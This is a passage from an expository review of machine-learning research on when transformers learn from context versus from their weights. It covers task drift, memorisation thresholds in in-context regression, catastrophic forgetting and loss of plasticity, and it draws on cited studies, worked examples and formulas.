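The Omniglot task is a cleaner test of change than the sinusoid task. In the sinusoid task, the averaging in the formula makes a more stable environment less varied too, and low task diversity can itself lead a model to memorise. For α below 1, the long-run variance of each parameter is (1−α)/(1+α) times the variance of a fresh draw, so at α = 0.8 the standard deviation is a third of its value at α = 0. In the Omniglot task, each label is 0 half the time in the long run for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, so raising γ makes labels last longer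 without changing their overall proportions.

Ku and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer for 50,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step. They then tested it with prompts that contradicted its weights. For each test they drew an unrelated task, built the prompt from it and compared the model's prediction with two answers: the one implied by the prompt and the one that was correct in the current training environment. If E_ICL is the error relative to the prompt's answer and E_IWL the error relative to the training environment's answer, the preference score is

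S = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

A score of 1 means the model follows the prompt completely, and 0 means it follows its weights. For example, a prediction with an error of 0.1 relative to the prompt's answer and 0.9 relative to the weights' answer scores 0.9. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous, because the prediction may be a compromise between the two answers or unrelated to both.

The model came to rely on its weights when tasks were stable, and on the context when tasks were volatile and cues were reliable. One of the paper's headings has this reversed, but the text and figures agree. In the sinusoid task, reliance on context fell steeply as α rose. In the Omniglot task, it depended mainly on cue reliability until α reached about 0.95, and dropped sharply only when α was close to 1.

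The late drop in Omniglot makes sense given how often each character is the query before its label switches. At α = 0.95, a label lasts 40 steps on average. If queries are spread evenly over the characters, each character is the query about three times in that period, so the model has little chance to store the label in its weights. At α = 0.999, a label lasts 2,000 steps on average, and each character is the query about 160 times.

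The one exception was when the Omniglot cues were perfect (ρ = 1): the model kept relying on the context even though the labels never changed. If ρ were 0.9, copying from the prompt would be wrong a tenth of the time, and memorised labels would eventually do better. With perfect cues, both strategies can reach perfect accuracy, so neither has an advantage. The model may keep using the context because a transformer can read cues easily, but Ku and colleagues also point to the difficulty of memorising 1,623 labels.

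This seems to conflict with the 2023 study, in which in-context learning faded even though the labels in the context were always correct. Training time may explain the difference. In that study, in-context learning had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps, ten times the length of Ku and colleagues' runs. The models and tasks differ too much to compare step counts directly, but the exception might disappear with longer training.

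### Which strategy comes first

The model also changed strategy in opposite directions in the two tasks. In the Omniglot task with fixed labels, it first relied on the context and gradually came to rely more on its weights. In the sinusoid task with α = 0.8, it first relied on its weights and only later on the context, especially when the cues were reliable.

Ku and colleagues explain this by how hard each strategy is to learn. To store the Omniglot labels, a network has to memorise 1,623 facts, whereas to use the context it only has to find the matching image and copy its label. For sine curves, storing is easier, because the network can quickly learn one typical curve, but to use the context it has to learn a procedure that fits a new curve to ten points. On this account, the easier strategy appears first, and the environment determines which one is better in the long run.

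They measured difficulty by the prequential codelength, the total loss over the whole of training:

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t; w_(t−1))

Here w_(t−1) stands for the model's parameters just before it trains on example t, so each term measures a prediction the model makes before learning the answer. A strategy the model picks up quickly has a low total. The researchers calculated this total for environments where only one strategy could work well. In-context learning had the lower total for Omniglot and in-weights learning for sine curves, which matches the order in which the strategies appeared.

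They also tested the explanation by making memorisation easier. With α = 0.999 and cues that were right 95% of the time, they reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100. The model now relied on its weights at first (preference score below 0.2) and later switched to the context. This is good evidence that difficulty determines the starting strategy.

The later switch is harder to explain, because labels that last 2,000 steps should be stable enough to store in the weights. It may have happened because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell during training. Stored labels are more accurate than a cue that is right 95% of the time only if the model relearns a switched label within about 100 steps, and smaller updates make that harder.

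The measure of difficulty also has a weakness, because it assumes that a strategy is as hard to learn alone as alongside the other. The two-layer network is a counterexample. It stalled on data solvable only from context, but quickly learned to use context when both strategies worked.

### When the rule changes inside the context

In all these experiments, each prompt followed a single rule. If the rule changes partway through a prompt, the model needs some way to give less influence to examples from before the change.

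Simple forms of attention have no such mechanism. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer that meets several linear rules in a row, with the same number of examples for each. If w_s is the vector of coefficients for rule s, then with long prompts the model's estimate of the current rule t is approximately the average of all the rules so far. The squared error from this averaging is

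‖(1/t) Σ_(s≤t) w_s − w_t‖²

If the coefficient is +1 for the first rule and −1 for the second, the estimate after both is 0 and the squared error is 1. More examples of each rule don't help, because the old examples increase along with the new ones. If the rules are similar, the earlier examples do little harm and can improve the estimate.

Li and colleagues also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The prompt contained examples of sentiment classification, then the same number of examples of sorting news by topic. With one example of each, accuracy on the news task was 58%, compared with 74% without the sentiment examples. With 19 of each, the difference disappeared. Accuracy dropped much more when the prompt ended with a sentiment question. It fell from 93% to 47% with one example of each task, and from 92% to 54% with 19. The researchers call this forgetting, but the sentiment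 examples were still in the prompt, and part of the drop could come from the model applying the wrong task to the last question.

One solution is to let the influence of old examples decay. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied gated linear attention, which multiplies its running summary of the context by a factor λ at each new example. With λ = 1, old and new examples count equally. With λ = 0.9, an example from ten steps back has about a third of the influence of a new one. In their problem, the coefficients drift gradually:

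w_i = γw_(i−1) + e_i

where e_i is random noise and γ, unlike in the Omniglot task, is the fraction of the old coefficients that carries over. Their approximations and experiments indicate that the error is lowest for some λ below 1. The best value depends on the drift and the noise, and it need not equal γ.

However, Qin and colleagues used one constant λ for all tokens, although the original form of gated attention can set a different factor for each. With a constant λ, the model discards old examples at the same rate whether or not the rule has changed, so it loses useful evidence while the rule is stable and recovers slowly when the rule changes suddenly. The researchers also found that gating improved a modified GPT-2, a small, older language model, at classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The meaning of the labels doesn't drift in that task, so the improvement is hard to attribute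 to tracking a changing rule.

Transformers can learn to detect a sudden change if their training prompts contain such changes. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on prompts of 30 examples in which one linear rule replaced another at a random point between the 10th and 20th example. The best possible method considers every point at which the change could have happened, makes a prediction for each and weights the predictions by how well each possibility explains the data:

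ŷ_t = Σ_k p_k(t) · m_k(t)

where m_k(t) is the prediction if the change came after example k, and p_k(t) is the probability of that, given the examples so far. The trained transformer's errors closely tracked those of this method. A standard training procedure, in which each prompt has only one rule, gives a model no reason to learn such a calculation. Li and colleagues' small transformers had that kind of training, which may be why earlier rules interfered so strongly with later ones.

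Dudley and colleagues also varied what they told the model about the change, by adding information about time to each example's position:

| What the model is told | Before the change | At the change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only the possible range | Hedges, so less accurate | Very large error | Recovers over several examples |
| The exact point, once it has passed | Hedges, so less accurate | Very large error | Catches up after one example |
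| The exact point, in advance | Most accurate | Error returns to its starting level | Learns the new rule from new examples |

Advance warning of a rule change stops the model from confidently applying the old rule, but it can't remove the error at the change itself, because the model has no examples of the new rule yet. However, when the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one in training, a model with advance warning learned to use the old examples too, and did about as well as the best method designed for that relationship.

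The model given no information did as well as the one given the range, because its training had always placed the change between examples 10 and 20. It had stored the range in its weights and used the context to find the exact point. The main tests placed the change at example 12, inside that range, so they don't show how well the model would detect a much earlier change or a second one.

People sometimes know when a change is coming. Dudley and colleagues applied a pretrained forecasting model, without retraining it, to records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. The prompt contained other episodes of policy change and the expected direction of each shift. Adding each record's distance in time from the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage shrank afterwards, as new case counts gave the model the same information.

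## When a model memorises its tasks and when it learns the general rule

A transformer that answers from its context can still depend heavily on its training. It may use the examples in the prompt to identify which of its training tasks it has been given, then apply what its weights store about that task. Or it may work out the rule from the examples alone, which also works for tasks that were not in its training. The two methods can give nearly the same answers on the training tasks, so researchers tell them apart using a problem simple enough that each method has an exact formula.

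### Two ways to solve the same regression

In in-context linear regression, a task is a vector w of D numbers, and every example in a prompt follows the same task:

y_k = w·x_k + ε_k

Here x_k is a random input vector and ε_k is random noise with variance σ². The transformer predicts each output from the new input and the examples before it. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) limited the number of training tasks to M, the task diversity. They drew the M tasks once from a standard Gaussian (bell curve) distribution in D dimensions and built each training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise. They tested the model on these M tasks and on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

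A learner that knows the list of M tasks should average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σ_m p_m w_m, with p_m proportional to exp(−(1/2σ²) Σ_j (y_j − w_m·x_j)²)

The technical name for this list-based estimator is dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. No other method has a lower average error on the training tasks. A learner that knows only that tasks come from a standard Gaussian should instead use ridge regression:

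ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y contains their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty that shrinks the estimated weights towards zero, and the penalty has less effect as examples accumulate. The formula doesn't use the list of training tasks.

Suppose D = 1, the known tasks are +1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. The first example has x = 1 and y = 0.5. The error is 0.5 under the +1 task and 1.5 under the −1 task, so their weights are proportional to e^(−0.5) and e^(−4.5). The weighted average of the two tasks is tanh(2), about 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

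| Examples in the prompt | List-based estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One, with x = 1 and y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Ten like it | 1.00 | 0.49 |

If the true task is on the list, the list-based estimate is better than ridge. After one example at x = 1, its squared error averages about 0.07 over the possible noise, compared with 0.20 for ridge. But if the true task is 0.5, which is not on the list, more examples push the list-based estimate towards the wrong answer, while ridge approaches 0.5.

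### The threshold with a fixed list

Training minimises the error on the M listed tasks, so a powerful enough network should eventually reach the list-based estimator for any M. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that transformers often don't. They trained an 8-layer model for 500,000 steps, with D = 8 and up to 16 examples per prompt. With up to about 64 tasks, the model matched the list-based estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The list-based estimator also approaches ridge as the list fills the space of possible tasks, but the transformer did so with far fewer tasks.

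The researchers then gave the model more prompts per task without adding tasks. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the model away from ridge. With 32,768 or more, it moved the model closer to ridge, even though the list-based solution would still have had a lower training loss. The task diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which this effect reverses, which here is between 16,384 and 32,768.

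The threshold depends on the problem and the model. It rose from about 2^14 tasks at D = 8 to 2^16 at D = 32, roughly in proportion to D, although the number of tasks needed for dense coverage of the space grows exponentially with D. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. This suggests the capacity to memorise matters, at least in small models. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

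### Why the general rule appears, and why it can fade

A transformer trained on a list of tasks somewhat shorter than the threshold can learn the general rule and then lose it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on lists of different lengths. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and later rose to that of the list-based estimator. With 362 or more, the error fell to that of ridge regression and stayed there.

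Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The list-based solution fits the training data better, but to use it the network has to store every task. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the log odds in favour of ridge after n training examples are roughly

Δλ·log n − Δℓ·n

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the list-based solution and Δℓ is the extra loss of ridge. Since log n grows much more slowly than n, complexity dominates early and loss dominates late. More tasks increase Δλ and shrink Δℓ, which postpones the switch to memorising. With very few tasks, the list-based solution is also the simpler one, so the model learns it directly.

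The formula also implies that ridge is always replaced eventually, but Carroll and colleagues did not see this happen above the threshold. They leave open whether the models lacked capacity, needed longer training or lost some of their ability to learn, or whether gradient descent does not follow the Bayesian theory here.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trade-off to predict transformers' outputs throughout training. With only three fitted constants, its predictions were very accurate. According to its formula, the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In one of its problems, where the model has to infer the mix of balls in an urn, even models trained on many tasks slowly moved towards memorising. This conflicts with the 2023 result from Raventós and colleagues, who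 studied a different problem and found that their smaller transformer's threshold did not move when they trained it four times as long, for 2 million steps. The threshold for a fixed list may therefore be permanent, or it may only mark where memorising takes longer than researchers have so far trained.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, attribute the threshold to how fast the network's circuits for memorising and for generalising learn relative to each other, not to limited capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tested this explanation with Markov chains, sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. With fewer than about 94 chains, a two-layer transformer memorised them without first learning the full general rule.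 This threshold roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the circuit for the general rule, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was reading. Both results are good evidence for the explanation. The researchers also infer a second, higher threshold set by capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises, and above the higher one it would never memorise.

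In a third account, a model learns the general rule on the way to memorising its tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) analyses kernel regression, which combines fixed features and learns the simpler parts of a function first. It begins by predicting from the average training task. It then learns how the tasks spread around that average, and at this stage it approximates ridge, the general rule. Later it learns the parts that depend on finer statistics of the task list, such as skewness, which pull its predictions towards individual tasks. A longer random list looks more Gaussian, and a Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance, so a longer list leaves less for the model to memorise.

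If this is right, how the training tasks are distributed matters more than how many there are. Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction. A simple network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly from them and showed no memorisation after a billion training examples. They also trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks. All the models approached the general rule at first. Those trained on ordinary random tasks then began to memorise, but a model whose tasks had no kurtosis (a fourth-order statistic related to how heavy a distribution's tails are) kept the general rule for the whole run.

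This account also fits simulations in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024). For a simplified transformer, the gap in performance between new and familiar tasks began to fall sharply once there were about as many tasks as dimensions, since fewer tasks can't cover every direction. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models can't represent the list-based solution, so the simulations don't show what determines whether a full transformer memorises its tasks or learns the general rule.

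### When the list keeps changing

All of these experiments used a fixed list of tasks, but Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues changed the list during training. They used 8-layer transformers in the setting of the 2023 study, with D = 8, up to 16 examples per prompt and σ² = 0.25. The number of tasks at any one time, M, ranged from 2 to 4,096. They trained each model for 524,000 steps and ran each combination of settings with seven random seeds.

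In the first set of experiments, every task drifted in a random walk. At each step, the training program proposed a new value for each task t,

t_new = (1 − γ/2)·t + √γ·ξ

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. It occasionally rejected a proposal, by a rule that keeps each task's long-run distribution exactly standard Gaussian. The step size γ therefore changes how fast the tasks move without changing which tasks are likely. Ignoring rejections, a task's correlation with its earlier value falls to about 37% after 2/γ steps. That takes 200,000 steps at the slowest drift, γ = 0.00001, and 200 steps at γ = 0.01.

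In the second set, each task kept its value for a while and then jumped to an unrelated one at a random time. Each task had R different values over the whole run, where R was 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With R = 1,000, a value lasted 524 steps on average.

Faster change made the models switch to ridge at lower M in both sets. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues defined this switch slightly differently from the one behind the 2023 threshold. They compared finished models and recorded the M at which these changed from resembling the list-based estimator to resembling ridge. Their largest M, 4,096, is below the 16,384 tasks at which Raventós and colleagues still saw longer training favour memorising. The results therefore apply to runs of this length, and much longer training could shift the boundary.

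Below the switch, the models kept re-memorising the current list. The researchers tracked this in separate runs with M = 32, one seed per setting and prompts of 64 examples. With a fixed list or slow drift (γ = 0.0001), the model's predictions stayed close to those of the list-based estimator for the current tasks during most of training. At γ = 0.001 and above, they moved towards ridge. Results were similar for the jumping tasks, where the model kept up at R = 10 but not at R = 100. In both cases, a model with 32 tasks kept up when they lasted tens of thousands of steps, but not fully when they lasted only a few thousand.

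The researchers also estimated the distribution of tasks implied by each model's predictions before it was given any examples. They started with an empty prompt, added a random input, sampled an output from the model's predictions and repeated this until they had 64 examples. They then used a least-squares fit to recover the task that the examples implied, and repeated the whole procedure 5,000 times to obtain the distribution. Under slow drift, the distribution followed the task list as it changed. At γ = 0.001 and 0.01 it lay between the current list and the long-run Gaussian, and at γ = 0.1 it closely matched the Gaussian, so the change from memorising to generalising was partly gradual.

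Very fast change with very few tasks produced neither solution. With M = 2 and γ = 0.01, the training error of all seven seeds swung chaotically between about 1 and 10. The average loss was close to that of ridge, even though the predictions were not. In the main experiments, training was also unstable at γ = 0.1 and above. Seven other runs diverged from the rest of their group, and the researchers replaced them with new seeds. At least one of the replaced runs had a fixed task list, so change wasn't the only source of instability.

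These failures suggest that change can't fully replace having several tasks at once. With only two tasks, every update pulls the network towards the same two answers, which soon go out of date. A run with a single one-dimensional task shows a milder version of the problem. At γ = 0.01, the model's expected task sometimes followed the moving task and sometimes stayed near zero, which is the average task. The one-number model also settles on the average when its target alternates quickly. Ridge starts from an estimate of zero too, but it allows for a wide range of tasks and updates the estimate from the examples.

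### What could explain the shift

Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues considered four explanations and rejected two. The first is exact Bayesian updating, for which the order of the data makes no difference. Over a long enough run, the tasks cover the standard Gaussian, for which ridge is the best solution, so an exact Bayesian learner should end up with ridge for any M. This argument is weaker for the slowest drift, which covers only a small part of the Gaussian in 524,000 steps. But even in a short run, this learner would weight old tasks as much as current ones, whereas the transformers followed the current list.

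The results don't fit the simpler explanation that a changing list just gives the model more tasks in total. With 32 tasks at a time, a model meets 320 tasks over the whole run if R = 10, and 32,000 if R = 1,000. If the threshold for a fixed list applied to this total, the shift would be much larger than the researchers found. In many runs the total was above that threshold, yet the model still used the list-based solution, and only for the current tasks.

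A refined version of the hypothesis counts only the tasks in the network's recent memory, which makes sense given catastrophic forgetting. Suppose that recent memory covers 10,000 steps and that training uses 32 tasks at a time, replacing each one when it ends. Recent memory would then contain about 640 tasks if each lasts 524 steps, but only about 38 if each lasts 52,400 steps. Under this hypothesis, faster change has the same effect as a longer fixed list of tasks. The hypothesis is hard to refute until someone specifies how long the memory is, because a suitable length could fit almost any size of shift.

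The remaining hypothesis is that changing the tasks biases the model towards structure that predicts well at all times. Here that structure is ridge regression, which is correct whichever tasks are current, while a stored list of tasks keeps going out of date. On this view, change favours ridge even when it adds no new tasks.

The experiments can't separate these two hypotheses, because faster change both puts more tasks into recent memory and makes the list less stable. The theories of the fixed threshold can't separate them either. One theory describes a race between circuits, in which drift should slow memorising and so help the general rule. The other describes a trade-off between loss and complexity, in which drift should limit how much evidence builds up for any one list. Both predict the direction of the effect correctly, but their authors tested them only on fixed lists.

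Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues suggest an experiment that cycles through a fixed pool of tasks. Suppose the pool has 64 tasks, of which eight are current at any time. The current tasks keep changing, but recent memory can never contain more than 64. The cycling model can be compared with a model trained on all 64 tasks in random order. If only recent memory matters, the cycling model should never be closer to ridge regression than the comparison model. If it is closer, that would be evidence for a bias towards stability. The speed of the cycle matters because, with very fast cycling, the network could store all 64 tasks, and that longer list would be stable too.

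They also suggest estimating the length of the memory at one rate of change and checking whether it predicts the results at another. A mismatch would mean that something besides recent memory contributes. No follow-up reporting either experiment appears to have come out by early December 2026, and both hypotheses may be partly right.

### What a toy regression can show about large models

Because the regression problem has two known solutions, researchers can tell exactly what a network has learned, which is rarely possible with a language model. The random-walk experiments also keep each task's long-run distribution the same at every speed. They show that the rate of change can affect which solution an ordinary transformer learns, but they don't show that change itself favours general rules.

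These numbers won't carry over to language models. Researchers have no agreed way to count the tasks in a body of text, and no formula for the general rule behind them. Each regression model also trained on about 134 million prompts with fresh examples of every task, whereas a language model may see many facts only a few times. The effect of model size is also uncertain. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, but larger language models usually train on more varied data as well.

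There is evidence that this order of events isn't limited to regression. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives it for artificial documents generated from hidden topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and a specialised one later replaces it. The in-context solution lasts longer when there are more topics. The analysis uses a simplified model with a fixed distribution, so it doesn't test the effect of changing the distribution.

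Another limit is that the new tasks in these tests come from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, so drift gives the model a wider sample of the distribution it will be tested on. The benefit of more tasks depends on this match. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks came from one part of a sphere and the test tasks from the opposite side. Transformers generalised only when the training region extended about 120 degrees from its centre (180 degrees would cover the whole sphere). In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) found that adding training tasks can even raise the error when the test tasks vary in different directions from the training tasks. A list of tasks that drifted within a narrow region might therefore lead the model to learn a rule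 that works only in that region.

In the regression task, the stable solution is also the general one, because ridge works throughout training and on every new task in the tests. In richer data, a shortcut could work throughout training and fail afterwards, and a bias towards stability would favour it just as much as the intended rule.

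## The lasting effects of training order

A transformer that memorises a new task list loses the old one. This did little harm in the drifting regression experiments, because later tests did not include the old tasks. Forgetting matters more when a language model gets worse at arithmetic while learning medical terms, since its users still want both. Training on changing data can also do damage that later training on good data does not repair, and it can make a network slower to learn anything new.

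### How new training overwrites old

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Training on new data changes every weight that affects the new answers, including weights that old answers depend on.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. In task A, the correct output for the input (1, 0) is 1, and training brings the weights to (1, 0). In task B, the correct output for the input (1, 1) is 0. Both weights have the same effect on the output for B, so gradient descent lowers them by the same amount, to (0.5, −0.5). The model then solves B, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, but nothing in the data for B favors them over a closer solution.

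Replay, the most direct remedy, mixes old examples into the new data. In the example, training on both tasks together leads to (1, −1). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model that mixes an old and a new component. Training this model on new data alone drives the old component's share to zero, even though the model could represent both correctly, and replay prevents this. A small amount of replay can be enough. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on a series of tasks, and its scores on earlier tasks fell by about 14 points on average. When the model was also trained on its own answers to earlier tasks, the drop shrank to 2.3 points with a replay budget of 1% and to 0.7 points with 10%.

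Another remedy is a penalty on changing the weights that matter for old tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a term proportional to

½ Σ_k F_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

where θ̃_k is the value of weight k after the old task, and F_k measures how sensitive the old outputs are to that weight. In the example, task A never uses w₂, so F is zero for w₂ and positive for w₁. Training then leaves w₁ alone and lowers w₂ to −1, which solves both tasks. Developers can also give each task its own parameters. This prevents overwriting, but the network grows with every task, the tasks help one another less, and the system has to know which task it is facing.

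### Early data that leave a permanent mark

Forgetting might suggest that the influence of early data simply fades. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it can last. They trained an 18-layer network for 2,500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For the last 1,500 epochs, every run used the full training set with correct labels. During the first 1,000, the researchers altered the data in one of three ways:

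- They started with a small part of the dataset and added images after every epoch.
- They gave all the images wrong labels and corrected some of them after every epoch.
- They did the same, but drew new random labels each epoch for the images still waiting for correction.

| First 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Changing random labels | 0.19% | 16.8% |
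| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The final training errors are almost the same, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the damage. The growing dataset did the most harm, even though it contained no false labels. Images that entered early also received more updates than the rest, so the runs differed in more than order. But 1,500 epochs of identical training did not remove the effect. The researchers used a constant learning rate and no batch normalisation, as is common in reinforcement learning. Other settings might allow more recovery.

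Igl and colleagues explain the damage by "legacy features". A feature here is an aspect of the image that the network has learned to respond to. If old features are useful for the new data, the network tends to reuse them instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks on altered data for 700 epochs and then on the full, correct data for 800. Between the two phases, they measured how useful the early features were by keeping them fixed and retraining only the last layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, but those that gave about 60% led to a marked drop in final test accuracy. If the early phase had simply left the networks harder to train, the least useful early data should have done the most damage, so that explanation is unlikely.

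The damaged network still labels its training images accurately, so a new network can learn from those labels without inheriting the damaged network's features. Igl and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network for 1,000 epochs to copy these labels. The new network matched the test accuracy of a network trained on unaltered data, although it was never trained on the true labels. In reinforcement learning the data keep changing, so they repeated the copying throughout training. The agents did better on unseen levels of several video games. In one game, test scores rose while training scores did not, as the explanation predicts.

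Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams showed in 2020 that warm-starting can hurt generalization. A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it did worse on test data than one trained from scratch on the full set, though both fitted the training data. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias in reinforcement learning, in which agents that train many times on their earliest experience can overfit to it and then learn poorly from later experience. Periodically resetting part of the network while keeping the stored experience reduced the problem.

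### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, which is different from forgetting old data. To separate the two, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, needed a long supply of equally hard tasks. They paired up 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others before moving to the next. They never returned to earlier pairs, so forgetting could not directly lower the scores. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

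Another experiment by Dohare and colleagues resembles warm-starting. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on five classes of images, then added five more at a time while keeping the old images in the training set. At every stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was more accurate at first but fell behind after 40 classes, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

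They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then worse and worse. When friction stayed constant, performance rose for about 3 million steps but then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Even with constant friction, the robot's training data kept changing as its behaviour changed.

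Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

- Many units had become "dead", meaning that they output zero for every input. The gradient through such a unit is also zero, so training cannot change its incoming weights.
- The weights had grown, which can slow gradient descent.
- The units had become more alike, so the network had fewer distinct features to build on.

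These three changes don't fully explain the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased the loss without noticeably worsening any of the three changes. Adam, an optimizer that many developers use by default, also increased the loss.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units during training. The algorithm keeps a running score u for each unit:

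u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and w_out stands for its outgoing weights. At intervals it gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network already does. New units are exempt for a while, because their scores start at zero. In the image network that kept gaining classes, the method replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. On the ImageNet pairs, a penalty on large weights also maintained plasticity, with or without small random changes to the weights.

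Language models can lose plasticity too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in turn. Each language lasted for 5 billion tokens before the next began, and the researchers repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Practice on the other languages at first helped all but the smallest models, but eventually every model became slower at learning Vietnamese. The onset roughly followed

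T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8.

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 result from Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that models of about that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. For a model the size of K2-Horizon, the formula gives about 240 trillion tokens, 16 times the number used to pretrain that model. This figure is only a rough guide, because K2-Horizon is more than a thousand times larger than any model in the experiment.

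Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a shuffled mixture of the eight languages, and these lost plasticity as well. After 475 billion tokens of the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test. When the languages came in turn, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Changing languages made this model lose plasticity sooner, but long training was enough to cause the loss. The internal signs of plasticity loss were again unreliable. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer became nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe loss showed no such trend.

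### When to keep the past and when to drop it

Starting again with random weights restores plasticity but discards everything the network knows. *FIRE* (2026) found that complete resets did poorly when language models continued pretraining on new data, even though the original models had already lost some plasticity. Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, developed a partial reset. Before each update, it moves a weight from its current value θ towards its initial value θ₀:

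γθ + (1 − γ)θ₀

The weight is unchanged when γ = 1 and reinitialized when γ = 0. The method estimates γ from how well the adjusted network predicts the next batch, so it keeps more of the old weights when the old solution still works. It also raises the learning rate as it resets the weights.

Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued in 2007 that a learner can do better by tracking, or continually adjusting to the part of a problem it currently faces, than by settling on the best fixed solution. This can hold even in a stationary environment, if successive situations are alike and the learner is too simple to represent the whole problem. The one-number model also did better by tracking when its target changed slowly.

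Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, work out when old data help with a new task. They compare a joint learner, which trains on all the tasks so far, with a fresh learner, which starts over at each new task and trains only on that one. The joint learner begins each task with an advantage, but it is looking for a compromise between tasks and may settle at a higher error. Let C_fresh and C_joint be the extra error that each learner accumulates before it settles, and I the amount by which the joint learner's final error is higher. If I is positive, the joint learner does better on average only when tasks last fewer than

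N = (C_fresh − C_joint) / I

steps. For example, if the extra errors are 60 and 10 and the final gap is 0.05, the fresh learner does better on tasks longer than 1,000 steps.

Experiments supported this. On photographs whose content changed gradually between 2004 and 2014, the joint learner averaged 68% accuracy over its training and the fresh learner 47%. With four times as much training per period, the joint learner's advantage fell to about 10 points. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the fresh learner did better, with 47% accuracy to the joint learner's 43%.

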